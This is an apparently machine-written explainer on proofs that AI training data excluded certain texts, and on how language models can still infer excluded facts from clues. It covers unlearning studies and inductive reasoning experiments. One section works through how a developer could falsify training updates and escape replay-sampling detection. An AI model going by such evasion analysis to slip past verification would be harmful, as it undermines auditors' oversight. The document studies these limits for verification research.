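# Whether AI models can infer facts that were removed from their training data

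## What a data-exclusion proof certifies

A data-exclusion proof is evidence, which a third party can check, that a developer trained a given model without any record that matches a stated criterion. Developers sometimes want to keep particular facts out of a model, such as the details of a dangerous method or the answers to a test that will later measure the model's ability. The obvious way is to delete every document that states such a fact from the training data, the text the model learns from, and train on the rest. The proof does not show that the model lacks the fact, because the remaining documents may imply it.

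A training dataset might refer to one city only as "City 50337", and its developer might remove every document stating that City 50337 is Paris. Some of the remaining documents give the city's distance from other places, about 340 km from London, 880 km from Berlin and 1,050 km from Madrid. On a map, the distances from London and Berlin leave two candidate points, Paris and a spot in the North Sea, and the distance from Madrid rules out the second. The developer can truthfully prove that no document in the training data stated that City 50337 is Paris, but language models trained on distances of this kind have still named the city.

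An excluded fact is one that no document left in the data states outright, such as "City 50337 is Paris" here. A clue is a document that makes an excluded fact more likely without stating it, as each distance does here. The exclusion test is the rule for deciding which records count as excluded. It may be based on an exact match, a shared run of words or a high score from an automatic classifier.

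A model's weights are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. In pretraining, a program adjusts the weights using a very large, general collection of text so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning is further training of the same weights on a smaller, chosen set of documents. A prompt is the text a user supplies when the finished model runs, and it doesn't change the weights. A chain of thought is reasoning a model writes out before it answers. An exclusion proof covers only training data, so if a user pastes the deleted document into a prompt, the model can repeat its contents and the proof is still true.

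### How a developer builds the proof

Training is a long series of updates. In each one, a program takes a batch of text and changes the model's weights so that the model predicts that batch better. The program usually also keeps running averages over earlier updates, called the optimizer state, which affect the next update. To show that no update used a given text, the developer must show that the list of batches is complete and accurate, which is nearly all of the difficulty, and that the text appears in none of them.

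In *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), Liu and Sharma present what they call the first system to do this for billion-parameter language models at a practical cost. The system starts with a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string. Changing one letter of the input gives an unrelated string, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same one. Recording the hash of a training batch commits the developer to that batch without revealing it, because any later substitute would have a different hash.

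The system then ties each update to its data by writing a record that contains compact fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update, along with the hash of the batch. The fingerprints at the end of one update must match those at the start of the next. Each record also carries a signature and a hash of the previous record, so nobody can later alter, drop or insert a record without breaking the chain. The first record fixes the starting weights and the training program. The system also measures the program's size, because a program with the forbidden text hidden in its code could train the model on that text without any data.

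The steps described so far do not stop a developer from hashing one batch and training on another, so some updates have to run twice. Once the record of an update is complete, a random draw computed from that record determines whether the update is checked. If it is, a program on the developer's machines replays it with the recorded training program and batch, then compares the outcome with the recorded one. Because the draw comes after the developer has committed to the record, the developer cannot know in advance which updates are safe to falsify. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the replays covered 1% of updates. Without repeating any of the training, the outside verifier reads the chain, confirms that the draws followed the rule and that the replays matched the record, and checks that the released weights came from the run.

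Only then does the verifier ask about a particular text. The system has fixed a window length L and hashed every run of L consecutive tokens in every batch. For tokens d₁ to d_L the hash is

d₁·a^(L−1) + d₂·a^(L−2) + … + d_L (mod p),

where a is a fixed number and p a large prime. The verifier computes the same quantity for each window of the text in question and looks for it in the record. Two different windows could in principle give the same value, so a match may be an accident. Identical windows always give the same value, so the absence of a match means that no declared batch contained that window.

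Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters (weights). Training a model of 2.02 billion parameters with it took at most 1.19 times the normal time and 1.11 times the normal memory.

The guarantee holds with a stated probability. Adding undeclared text to an update normally changes the optimizer state as well as the weights, and a replay compares that state in full. If 1% of updates are checked, each such update therefore goes undetected with a probability of at most 0.99, so a single one will probably be missed. The chance that k of them all go undetected is at most 0.99^k, which is about 37% for 100 falsified updates and under 1% for 500. The proved bound is much looser for a developer who keeps the optimizer state correct and hides a change to the weights where the fingerprint does not measure it. For that attack, Liu and Sharma rely on an experiment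 with a 100-million-parameter model, in which they optimized directly against the fingerprint and still could not meaningfully change the model's output without detection.

The idea goes back to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), in which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud defined a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. Their tests were heuristic, and they acknowledged that any check that takes much less compute than retraining would almost certainly miss a difference of only a few items between the declared dataset and the real one.

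The newer system has two limits for anyone who wants to use it to keep a fact out of a model. First, it gives the verifier access to the starting weights but certifies nothing about them. If the run begins from a pretrained model, the certificate covers only the fine-tuning, and the excluded text may have been used in earlier training. Second, in their list of what each level of disclosure can support, Liu and Sharma include protection against false claims that a text was withheld only when the verifier has access to the training data as well as the model. When the verifier has only the final weights, the list covers undeclared additions, such as test questions slipped into training.

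### Why cryptographers cannot yet prove every step

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for sampling. It is a cryptographic certificate that a computation ran as claimed, which anyone can check quickly and which reveals nothing about the private inputs. In principle, a developer could prove every update this way without showing anyone the data, but the proofs take a long time to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, cite two to four minutes to prove one step of low-rank fine-tuning on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Low-rank fine-tuning is a light form of training that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged.

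They trace the slowness to a mismatch in computation. AI chips do fast, approximate arithmetic on short numbers, while these proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a prime. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one such step on a 7-billion-parameter model, that takes about 2.9 terabytes of allocated memory. The prover has to commit cryptographically to all of it and, at larger sizes, also move it in and out of the chip's memory.

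Full training is harder to prove than a single light step because it is long, often randomized, and each update depends on the last. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues judge in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that verifiable training lags far behind what state-of-the-art models would require. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cited an estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They think a different design could produce a working proof of concept in roughly 36 months, with single-digit-percent overhead during training. Their design also has the developer hash intermediate results during training and prove only the steps an auditor picks.

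Some existing systems are fast because they prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes 41 to 59 seconds for the operations it covers on models with a little over a billion parameters, but it leaves out the backward pass and the optimizer, the parts of training that use data to change the weights. It certifies a model's score on sequences that an auditor chooses, which isn't enough to determine which documents the developer used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closer to an exclusion proof, because its proof fails if a sample that the data policy forbids is swapped in, but it covers only lightweight fine-tuning.

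Statistical methods look for traces of the text in the finished model's predictions. Most can give evidence only that a text was in the training data. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) points out that failing to find traces is not evidence of absence, and offers a separate test for absence that works on whole datasets. This test is useful where no training record exists, but its result is still an inference from the model's behaviour.

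From here on, we consider what follows about the model if the proof is sound and the developer honest, meaning that the list of batches is complete, the starting weights are clean, and nobody has added anything that the replays failed to detect.

### A claim about records and a claim about knowledge

Write D for the training dataset and T for the exclusion test, with T(x) true when record x counts as excluded. The certified statement is

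for every x in D, T(x) is false.

The statement that a regulator or a worried developer usually wants is different:

the model trained on D cannot state F,

where F is the excluded fact. The city example shows that the first does not imply the second. Grant the developer a perfect test, one that catches every sentence identifying City 50337 as Paris, in any wording and any language. Let D hold the distances and some ordinary geography. T(x) is then false for every record. Now imagine two training procedures. One merely stores sentences and retrieves them on request, and its model cannot name the city. The other produces a model that can work out a location from distances, and its model can. The data, the test and the certified statement are identical in the two cases, and only in one of them does the model lack the fact. So the certified statement cannot settle the matter, however strong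 the cryptography behind it.

The proof doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge of F, because T checks each record separately, whereas the model's weights depend on all the records together. A distance of 340 km from London, taken alone, hardly favours Paris, since Amsterdam is nearly the same distance away. P(F | x) may barely exceed P(F) for every single record x while P(F | D) is close to 1. Concluding that the model doesn't know F requires a further premise that the proof doesn't include, either that the remaining data don't point to F or that this kind of model, trained in this way, won't infer F from them.

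Training a model on a document also does not guarantee that the model can reproduce it. Shen, Liu and colleagues note in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that even deliberate attempts to extract training text from a model do not recover all of it.

Real exclusion tests are also far from perfect. Shen and colleagues warned in January 2026 that cryptographic methods depend on exactness, so a small change of wording gives a completely different hash even when the meaning is the same. For this reason, they call membership in a dataset a "fuzzy concept". An inspector who searches for a string of words probably also wants to find paraphrases and translations, but tests based on shared runs of tokens miss near-copies. The window hashes in *Training Witnesses* have this limit. If the verifier searches for "City 50337 is Paris" and the data contain "Paris is the place listed as City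 50337", the query may well return no match, which is correct because the wording differs. A classifier based on meaning would catch more, but the developer would then be certifying that the classifier gave every record a low score, and the value of that result depends on how good the classifier is.

Near-copies and clues can both let a model recover an excluded fact. A better test can remove near-copies because they state the fact, but a test built to find such statements will correctly keep clues, which only imply it. The developer could widen T to cover the distances too, but would need to know beforehand which documents count as clues, which is hard in a collection the size of the web.

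### Out-of-context reasoning

When a model identifies the city, it is doing out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines this as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text the model is processing at the time. For excluded facts, the relevant case is when the model saw the premises only in training and answers without writing out any steps.

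One form is two-hop reasoning, in which the model answers a question by combining two facts that it learned separately. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The two facts are that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won that year's prize. If the model immediately replies "Camilo José Cela", it presumably combined them in its forward pass, the computation that runs from the input text to the next token. Each fact is stated in some document, so a developer who deleted every sentence linking Cela to Swift would still leave both facts in the training data.

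In inductive out-of-context reasoning, the model infers a hidden fact or rule from many training documents that each reveal only a little of it, and can then state it. Evans illustrates this with the city example, from a 2024 paper by Treutlein and colleagues. No pair of stated facts gives the answer, so the model has to find one that fits all the distances. Evans suggests that some of this inference may happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to represent what it has seen. The conclusion may therefore already be in the weights in some form when a user asks about City 50337. In the two-hop case, it is more natural to suppose that the model puts the answer together when asked.

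A model that writes out a chain of thought can reach the same conclusions by another route. It can write down that Swift was born in 1989, then recall who won that year, combining the two facts in visible text. This is in-context reasoning by Evans's definition, even though both facts came from training. The exclusion proof doesn't rule out either route.

Evans acknowledges that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorized it, so they look for questions whose answers are unlikely to appear in writing. The Taylor Swift question is probably one, but nobody can search all of a commercial model's training data to confirm it. An exclusion proof would remove much of that doubt. If a sound proof with a good test shows that no training document stated the fact, and the model outputs it anyway with no help from the prompt, the model either guessed it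 or inferred it from the remaining data.

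## Which missing facts the remaining data determine

A model can infer an excluded fact F only if the remaining data D support the inference. Researchers can study whether they do without training a model, because the answer doesn't depend on whether a particular model draws the conclusion. Let P(F | D) be the probability that an ideal reader would assign to F after reading all of D and working out everything it implies. If reading D raises this probability close to 1, D contains enough evidence to infer F. No model trained on D can do better than guess if reading D doesn't change the probability.

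### Adding up clues

Suppose a developer has removed every document that names the catalyst in a secret industrial process, and about a thousand compounds could be the one. The true answer, F, starts at odds of 1 to 1,000. By Bayes' rule, a clue multiplies these odds by

P(clue | F) / P(clue | not F),

which compares how likely the document would be if F were true with how likely it would be otherwise. A supplier's notice that a certain factory has ordered more of a certain metal might be twice as likely if F is true. Take twenty clues of that strength, and let them be independent, so that once we know whether F is true, none of them makes another more or less likely. Each one then doubles the odds.

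| Clues left in the data | Odds of F | Probability of F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 to 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 64 to 1,000 | 6% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 51% |
| 20 | about 1,049 to 1 | 99.9% |

An exclusion test that scores documents one at a time finds none that reveals F, because each document on its own raises the probability of F only from 0.1% to 0.2%. A filter strict enough to catch a shift that small would also remove a great deal of ordinary text. To bring the probability of F below 10%, the developer has to remove fourteen of the twenty documents, and any fourteen will do. Language models have inferred a coin's bias from clues of this kind, each a single coin flip.

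Suppose the missing fact F is a password of eight lower-case letters that a machine drew at random from about 209 billion possibilities. If no other text depends on the password, every remaining document is as likely under this password as under any other. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so even a million documents don't change the odds, and deleting the documents that state the password is enough to keep a model from inferring it. But it is easy to miss text that does depend on it. Someone may have written down the first three letters, and some numbers that look arbitrary can be recovered because a program generated them from a starting value that people can guess.

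Real clues are seldom independent, and multiplying their ratios as if they were can go badly wrong in either direction. The correct ratio for a second clue x₂ takes the first, x₁, as already read:

P(x₂ | x₁, F) / P(x₂ | x₁, not F).

If twenty websites copy the same supplier's notice, the first copy doubles the odds and the other nineteen leave them unchanged. The final odds are therefore 1 to 500, not 1,049 to 1.

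Several clues can also fit the same rival explanation. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Person A, the chief executive of Company X. Other text mentions that A oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions, but all of that could be just as true of a chief operating officer. If A was initially equally likely to hold either post, and such documents are equally likely in both cases, no number of them can raise the probability of "chief executive" above one half. Similarly, any number of documents repeating City 50337's distances from London and Berlin would not rule out the rival point in the North Sea.

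Dependence between clues can also make them stronger. Suppose the removed fact F is the door code 481. One document contains the random number 305, and another contains 786, which it describes as the digit-by-digit sum of the door code and the number in the first document. Either document alone leaves all thousand codes equally likely, so a filter that checked each document separately would keep both, even if it measured perfectly what each one reveals. With both documents, subtracting 305 from 786 digit by digit gives the code.

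### Facts that follow by logic

The remaining data entail some of the removed facts, so a model can infer them without weighing probabilities. Much of the work on this comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) defines success as making the altered model as uncertain about the answer as a model trained on the data without the fact. This roughly means that the model should give the removed fact F the probability P(F | D), where D is the remaining data. By this definition, a model could unlearn F perfectly and still answer correctly if D implies F. Yet the paper also treats a refusal to answer as a sign of success, which makes sense only for facts that D does not determine.

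Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set a stricter standard, under which nobody may be able to derive the target from what is left. They write a fact as two names and a relation, such as (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross), and a rule as conditions with a consequence:

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y).

One rule is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. (In real families this is only strong evidence, because Y could be X's stepchild.) The deductive closure of a set of facts is everything one can reach from them by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned when it lies outside the closure of the remaining facts.

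Their target is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross", which follows from Camila's marriage to Xavier and Xavier's being Wyatt's father. To make the case a little more like a real family, give Wyatt a sister, Nora. A developer deletes the target sentence and leaves these four:

- Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.
- Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
- Wyatt Ross's sister is Nora Ross.
- Nora Ross's mother is Camila Flores.

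The marriage and the identity of Wyatt's father together imply the target by the rule above. The sister link and the identity of Nora's mother also imply it, by another rule in the set, under which a sister's mother is one's own mother. Deleting only the marriage therefore leaves the target derivable from the second pair. The developer has to delete one fact from each pair, and there are four ways to do this. Wu and colleagues call such a deletion minimal because restoring either fact makes the target derivable again.

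If the data also include the sentence "Nora Ross's father is Xavier Ross", one of the four deletions stops working. When the developer removes the sentences about Wyatt's father and Nora's mother, the sister link and the new sentence still imply that Xavier is Wyatt's father, and that fact and the marriage together imply the target. Removing the sentences about Wyatt's father and the sister link still works, because no remaining sentence mentions Wyatt.

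Even a small set of facts can contain many of these routes. Wu and colleagues built a test set of 100 fictitious people with 400 family relations and 48 rules for deducing relations from one another. Preventing a single relation from being deduced can require deleting more than ten facts, and for more than half of the facts, their search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to delete.

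A closure also depends on its list of rules, and much real inference follows no listed rule. Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the rules with a judge, OpenAI's o4-mini. They took 200 target facts that a model knew from a large public database, applied unlearning methods, and collected the related facts the model still held. The judge then scored from 0 to 5 how strongly those related facts supported each target fact. When the evaluation took related facts into account, measured unlearning success fell by at least 20% in most settings and by more than 30% in over half of them.

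In one case, the model had lost the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. These are a good clue to the missing fact but don't entail it, since a property company can hire different architects for different buildings. The scores measure what a capable outsider could work out from the facts, so they are better evidence about P(F | D) than about the model's own reasoning.

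Removing supporting facts has a drawback, because people want a model to retain many of them. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley in the Harry Potter novels. If the fact that they are siblings is removed from a model, the model can still infer it from the fact that Arthur and Molly are the parents of both. Wang and colleagues treat the supporting facts as a network of routes to the removed fact. They weight each supporting fact by the model's confidence in it, then use an algorithm to find the set with the lowest total weight that blocks every route, known as a minimum cut.

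They tested this on the 100 facts with the most support in the novels and counted about 28 routes per fact in a Gemma model and 32 in a Qwen model. The table gives their results for one of five unlearning methods. The blocking score approaches 1 as the model's confidence in the routes to the target falls. The other column is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answers stayed the same.

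| Facts removed | Gemma: blocking score | Gemma: nearby facts unchanged | Qwen: blocking score | Qwen: nearby facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

Part of this damage comes from the unlearning methods, which also disturb facts they don't target. A developer who leaves documents out before training loses only what those documents contained, so exclusion should do less damage than these figures suggest. Finding the routes is hard in both cases. On the Gemma model, Wang and colleagues' automated search kept 1,376 valid routes, compared with 2,794 from a map of facts they built from the novels. A general training set is far larger than a series of novels, and nobody has a complete map of the facts in it.

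### Arbitrary and systematic facts

It would help a developer to know in advance which removed facts a model could still infer. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a study of why language models produce false statements, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. No rule determines an arbitrary fact, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. A systematic fact follows from rules that a model could learn from other examples. Their example is that 572 is less than 120,523, which a model can get right even if nobody ever wrote it down.

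They make arbitrariness precise with an assumption they call regularity. In its strict form, all statements that don't appear in the training data are equally likely to be true, given that data.

Whether a fact is arbitrary depends on the dataset as well as the fact. Kalai and Vempala don't count lunches as arbitrary facts for people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, because earlier lunches predict the next one. "City 50337 is Paris" is arbitrary in a dataset that has only the code name, because somebody picked the number freely, but it becomes systematic when the dataset also includes distances from City 50337 to other cities. A list of facts that are safe to exclude can therefore go out of date when the developer adds new data, even if those data mention none of the listed facts.

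The remaining data only partly determine many missing facts. They may make an unseen statement more plausible than its alternatives but still leave it in doubt, as ten clues did for the catalyst. The regularity assumption excludes such statements, so a theory of inferable facts has to relax that assumption.

### Counting the facts that appear once

The theory begins by estimating how much is missing. Suppose each of a million documents reports one lunch, and 200,000 of these lunches are each reported in only one document. A method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good then estimates that about 20% of further reports from the same source would describe lunches absent from the million documents. The intuition is that when many facts appear only once in a sample, the sample is far from covering everything in its source. A fact that appears exactly once in training is called a monofact,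 and the monofact rate, μ, is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents, here 0.2.

A calibrated model's probabilities match actual frequencies. If it gives each statement in a group a probability of one in a million, each makes up, on average, one in a million of the statements in real text. About 20% of such a model's output must be lunches absent from its training data. Under regularity, the model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true, so nearly all of that 20% is false. This illustrates Kalai and Vempala's main result, that a calibrated model writing without a prompt produces false statements of the arbitrary kind at a rate close to μ or higher. The exact bound subtracts miscalibration and two smaller terms. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, describe the two smaller terms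 as negligible for realistic amounts of data.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, noticed that true statements absent from the data must come out of the same 20%. They replaced regularity with a division of statements into three groups. The first contains statements that appeared in training. The second, called the frontier, contains unseen statements that are plausible given the training data, each true with a probability between α and β, two numbers strictly between 0 and 1. The third contains all other unseen statements. Almost all of these are false, and regularity still applies to them.

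By their Proposition 5, the expected ratio of true to false statements that a model produces from the frontier must lie between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β). With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, that means at least one true statement for every nine false ones, and at most as many true statements as false ones. This follows because the model's output on the frontier is a weighted mixture of statements that each have between a 10% and a 50% chance of being true, so a statement drawn from the mixture also has a chance in that range.

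The two theorems bound the expected probability that an unprompted text contains a true frontier statement, which Uzunoglu and colleagues call a discovery. Theorem 6 sets a ceiling of

β · (μ + c + √(3 ln(3/δ) / N)),

and Theorem 7 sets a floor of

α · (1 − ρ) · (μ − c − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / N)).

N is the number of training documents, c is the model's calibration error, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and ρ is the share of the model's unseen output that falls outside the frontier. Outside the frontier, false statements outnumber all true ones by a factor of at least e^m.

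If μ, α and β stay at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, with a million documents, and c = 0.02, δ = 0.05, ρ = 0.4 and m = 20, the ceiling is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.02 + 0.0035), or about 11.2%, and the floor is 0.06 × (0.2 − 0.02 − 0.0054), or about 1.0%. Doubling μ to 0.4 roughly doubles both. These inputs are illustrative, and Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice.

Both theorems assume that each document contains one statement, that all the documents are true, and that they are independent draws from one source. The theorems also require frontier separation, which means that when statements are grouped by the probability the model gives them, no group contains both a frontier statement and a statement from training. A model that infers well might break this condition, because it could give an inferred fact about the same probability as one in its training data.

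To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on data whose monofact rate they set while keeping the number of examples fixed. In the materials task, the prompt lists chemical elements, desired properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and the model must propose the exact formula. The training formulas came from a November 2024 snapshot of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in its September 2025 snapshot, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. A monofact in this task is a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that occurs in only one training example.

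With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula for 21.3% of the test materials when no combination of elements was unique, and for 27.8% when every combination was. In the genomics task, the model had to name the one edit to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would change its regulatory activity in three cell types by stated amounts. Both models also succeeded more often at this task as the monofact rate rose.

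In further runs, Uzunoglu and colleagues drew every training set from the same number of element combinations, because a high monofact rate usually comes with more varied examples. Success still rose with the monofact rate. When they trained for three or five passes over the data instead of one, calibration error rose with the monofact rate and the trend in success disappeared, which fits how c enters the floor. On held-out materials from the same snapshot as the training data, false formulas increased together with correct ones, as expected from Proposition 5.

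The experiments are good evidence that rare examples help a model reach truths it has not seen, but weaker evidence for the bounds themselves. At a monofact rate of zero, the ceiling shrinks to β times the calibration and sampling errors, yet the model still found 21.3% of the formulas. This doesn't refute Theorem 6, because the theorem bounds a share of unprompted output, while the experiment counted success in any of 16 prompted attempts. But most of the successes must have had a source other than rare examples. Pretraining is an obvious candidate, because both models had already been trained on an enormous amount of other text, in which a combination that was unique in the new training data may have appeared many times.

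### From unprompted text to a pointed question

A developer who has excluded F wants to know how the model will answer a question about F, but the two theorems concern what it writes unprompted. Suppose City 50337 comes up in one of every billion unprompted texts. Whether the model always or never names Paris in those texts changes the total by at most a billionth, so a ceiling of 11.2% on that total places no limit on the answer to "Which city is City 50337?" Prompts clearly matter in the materials task, where success at the highest monofact rate fell from 27.8% to 13.9% when Uzunoglu and colleagues cut the prompt down to the chemical elements alone.

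The estimate of what is missing also assumes that facts are missing by chance. In the earlier example of a million documents with 200,000 monofacts, if 50,000 documents state one well-known fact and the developer deletes them all, the monofact rate rises only slightly, from 0.200 to 0.211, because the total is smaller. Uzunoglu and colleagues accept that their result need not hold when the test material comes from a different distribution than the training data, and deliberate deletion creates such a difference.

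The frontier also leaves out the facts that should worry a developer most, those whose truth the remaining data already determine, because Uzunoglu and colleagues group them with the observed statements. With ten clues left in the data, the catalyst statement is at 51% and belongs to the frontier. With twenty, it exceeds any reasonable β, so their definition of a discovery no longer covers it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the developer's question by extending the earlier bound to include prompts. Suppose there are 100 million training examples, and 20% of them are birthday questions that appear only once with an answer. The paper's Theorem 2 then puts the model's error rate on such questions at no less than about 18%, minus miscalibration. But the theorem assumes that each answer is drawn at random, independently of the others, so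 no other document gives a clue. Under that assumption, a birthday is like the password in the earlier example, but with 365 possibilities. The theorem does not apply if one document says that a person was born on the day of the first Moon landing and another gives the date of the landing.

None of these results gives a number for a particular fact that has clues in the data. Getting one requires examining the clues and how they depend on one another.

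A fact may be infeasible to extract even when P(F | D) is close to 1. Kalai and colleagues mention questions of the form "What is the decryption of c?" With public-key encryption, the encrypted message and the public key together determine the original text, so an ideal reader with unlimited time would be certain of it. If the encryption is sound, no feasible computation can recover the text, so a developer who excludes only the original text, leaving the encrypted message and key in the data, has in practice kept it from the model.

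## Experiments that hide a fact and train on its consequences

A model may fail to infer a fact even when its training data are enough to determine it. To test whether models make such inferences, researchers can invent a fact, write many documents that describe its consequences without stating it, and train a model on them. Because the fact is invented, it appears nowhere else in the training data, and researchers don't have to prove that it was removed. If the trained model then states the fact more often than guessing would explain, it must have worked it out from the documents.

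Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, introduced this design for inductive out-of-context reasoning, and the City 50337 example is theirs. They write z for the hidden value. One procedure, φ_T, generates training documents from z, and another, φ_E, generates test questions from it:

d₁, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z) and Q ~ φ_E(z).

The questions differ in form from the documents, and a model can do well on them only by learning the value of z, which is the excluded fact. Each document is a clue to that value.

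Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks of this kind. The training data included no questions that ask for z directly. At test time, the models had to answer without any of the clues in the prompt and without a chain of thought.

| Task | Hidden value | A training document | A test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | Which country is City 50337 in? |
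| Coins | A coin lands heads 70% of the time | One flip came up heads | Did 100 flips more likely give 70 heads or 80? |
| Functions | f divides by 3 and rounds down | f(19) = 6 | What does f compute? |
| Mixture of Functions | The rules in use are x − 1 and 3x | 76 gives 75, 45 gives 44, −19 gives −20 | Which of these five rules could be in use? |
| Parity Learning | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | What is X2? |

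### Naming a city from its distances

The five hidden cities in Locations were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each identified by a random number. Treutlein and colleagues used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, because closer cities, such as London, Berlin and Madrid in the earlier illustration, would have made the task too easy. They compared each hidden city with 500 known cities, gave both the distance and the compass direction, and phrased each question in five ways, for 5,000 examples per hidden city. Comparisons among the hidden cities bring the total to 5,045 per city, or 25,225 in all. They also shifted each distance by a random amount of up to 200 km and rounded it to the nearest hundred, so that a model could not match it to a figure memorized in pretraining.

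These clues are still enough to identify each hidden city, so if a model names the wrong one, the cause is not a lack of information. Random errors of this size largely cancel out over 500 cities in many directions, and an ideal reader with a globe could place each hidden city to within 10 or 20 km.

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned ten GPT-3.5 models, each with different code numbers. Without answer options, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. One test asked for a common food in the hidden city and offered five choices, four of them from neighbouring countries. The models gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a blind guess.

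The models also predicted distances to faraway cities that the training data had left out, with an average error of 283 km. This error measures how well they learned the training task, not how far the location they inferred was from Paris, so a model can make errors of this size and still name Paris.

The wording of the prompts probably raised the score. In both training and testing, every prompt began with a note that a GPS company gives cities numerical codes and that the assistant can look up their real names, so the model was choosing among cities from the start. Ordinary text has no such note to indicate that something is missing and what kind of thing it is.

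Treutlein and colleagues also deliberately chose famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models answered Istanbul, even if the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers attribute this to a bias from pretraining towards well-known places. On this account, the models initially favoured Istanbul so strongly that the clues did not change their answer, although the same clues would have persuaded an ideal reader. The models could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. An excluded fact with an obscure answer, such as a rarely mentioned compound, may therefore be harder to infer than the 56% suggests.

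### Coins, functions and sums

Each document in the Coins task reports a single flip in a few lines of Python code. Every model trained on four coins: two fair ones, one that favoured heads and one that favoured tails by the same amount. The favoured side came up 70% of the time for half of the models and 80% for the other half. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips. In that many flips, a coin that favours heads would land heads about 85 times at 70% and 98 times at 80%, and chance typically moves the count by about five. The training data held 1,500 examples for each coin, well above the minimum.

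When asked to choose between 70% and 80%, every model preferred 80%. Models trained on 80% coins preferred it more strongly, and by comparing the probabilities that different models gave this answer, Treutlein and colleagues correctly classified 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. So the weights did carry the information, but someone with only one model would have got the answer "80%" whichever coin it had trained on, possibly because the models exaggerated what they learned. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, they all put the probability of heads above 90%, and Treutlein and colleagues don't know why.

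In the Functions task, the models were trained on outputs of 19 simple functions, each under a random six-letter name, for whole numbers between −99 and 98. Afterwards GPT-3.5 could write a correct Python definition for most of the simpler functions, but it struggled with combinations such as 3x + 2. Results sometimes differed greatly between similar functions. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of success with x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. In a separate run, models could define functions with constants as large as the 883 in x + 883, so the successes do not depend on the functions being common in pretraining text.

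The models could also work backwards from an output to an input. This is a little surprising because models that have learned "A is B" tend to fail when asked about B, a problem known as the "reversal curse". The models were worse at combining functions that they had seen only separately. When they had to add, subtract or chain these functions, they beat the baseline by at most 20 percentage points, even though Treutlein and colleagues had trained them on examples of such combinations with other functions.

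A model that can use a hidden rule can't necessarily state it. In an online discussion of the paper, Treutlein and colleagues reported a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well a model predicted a function's outputs for inputs outside the training range and how well it defined the function. For the function 1.75x, one model predicted 82% of these outputs correctly, but its definitions included 1.5x, 2x, 3.5x and 15.23x. A developer who checks for an excluded fact only by asking for it could miss that a model uses the fact in other answers.

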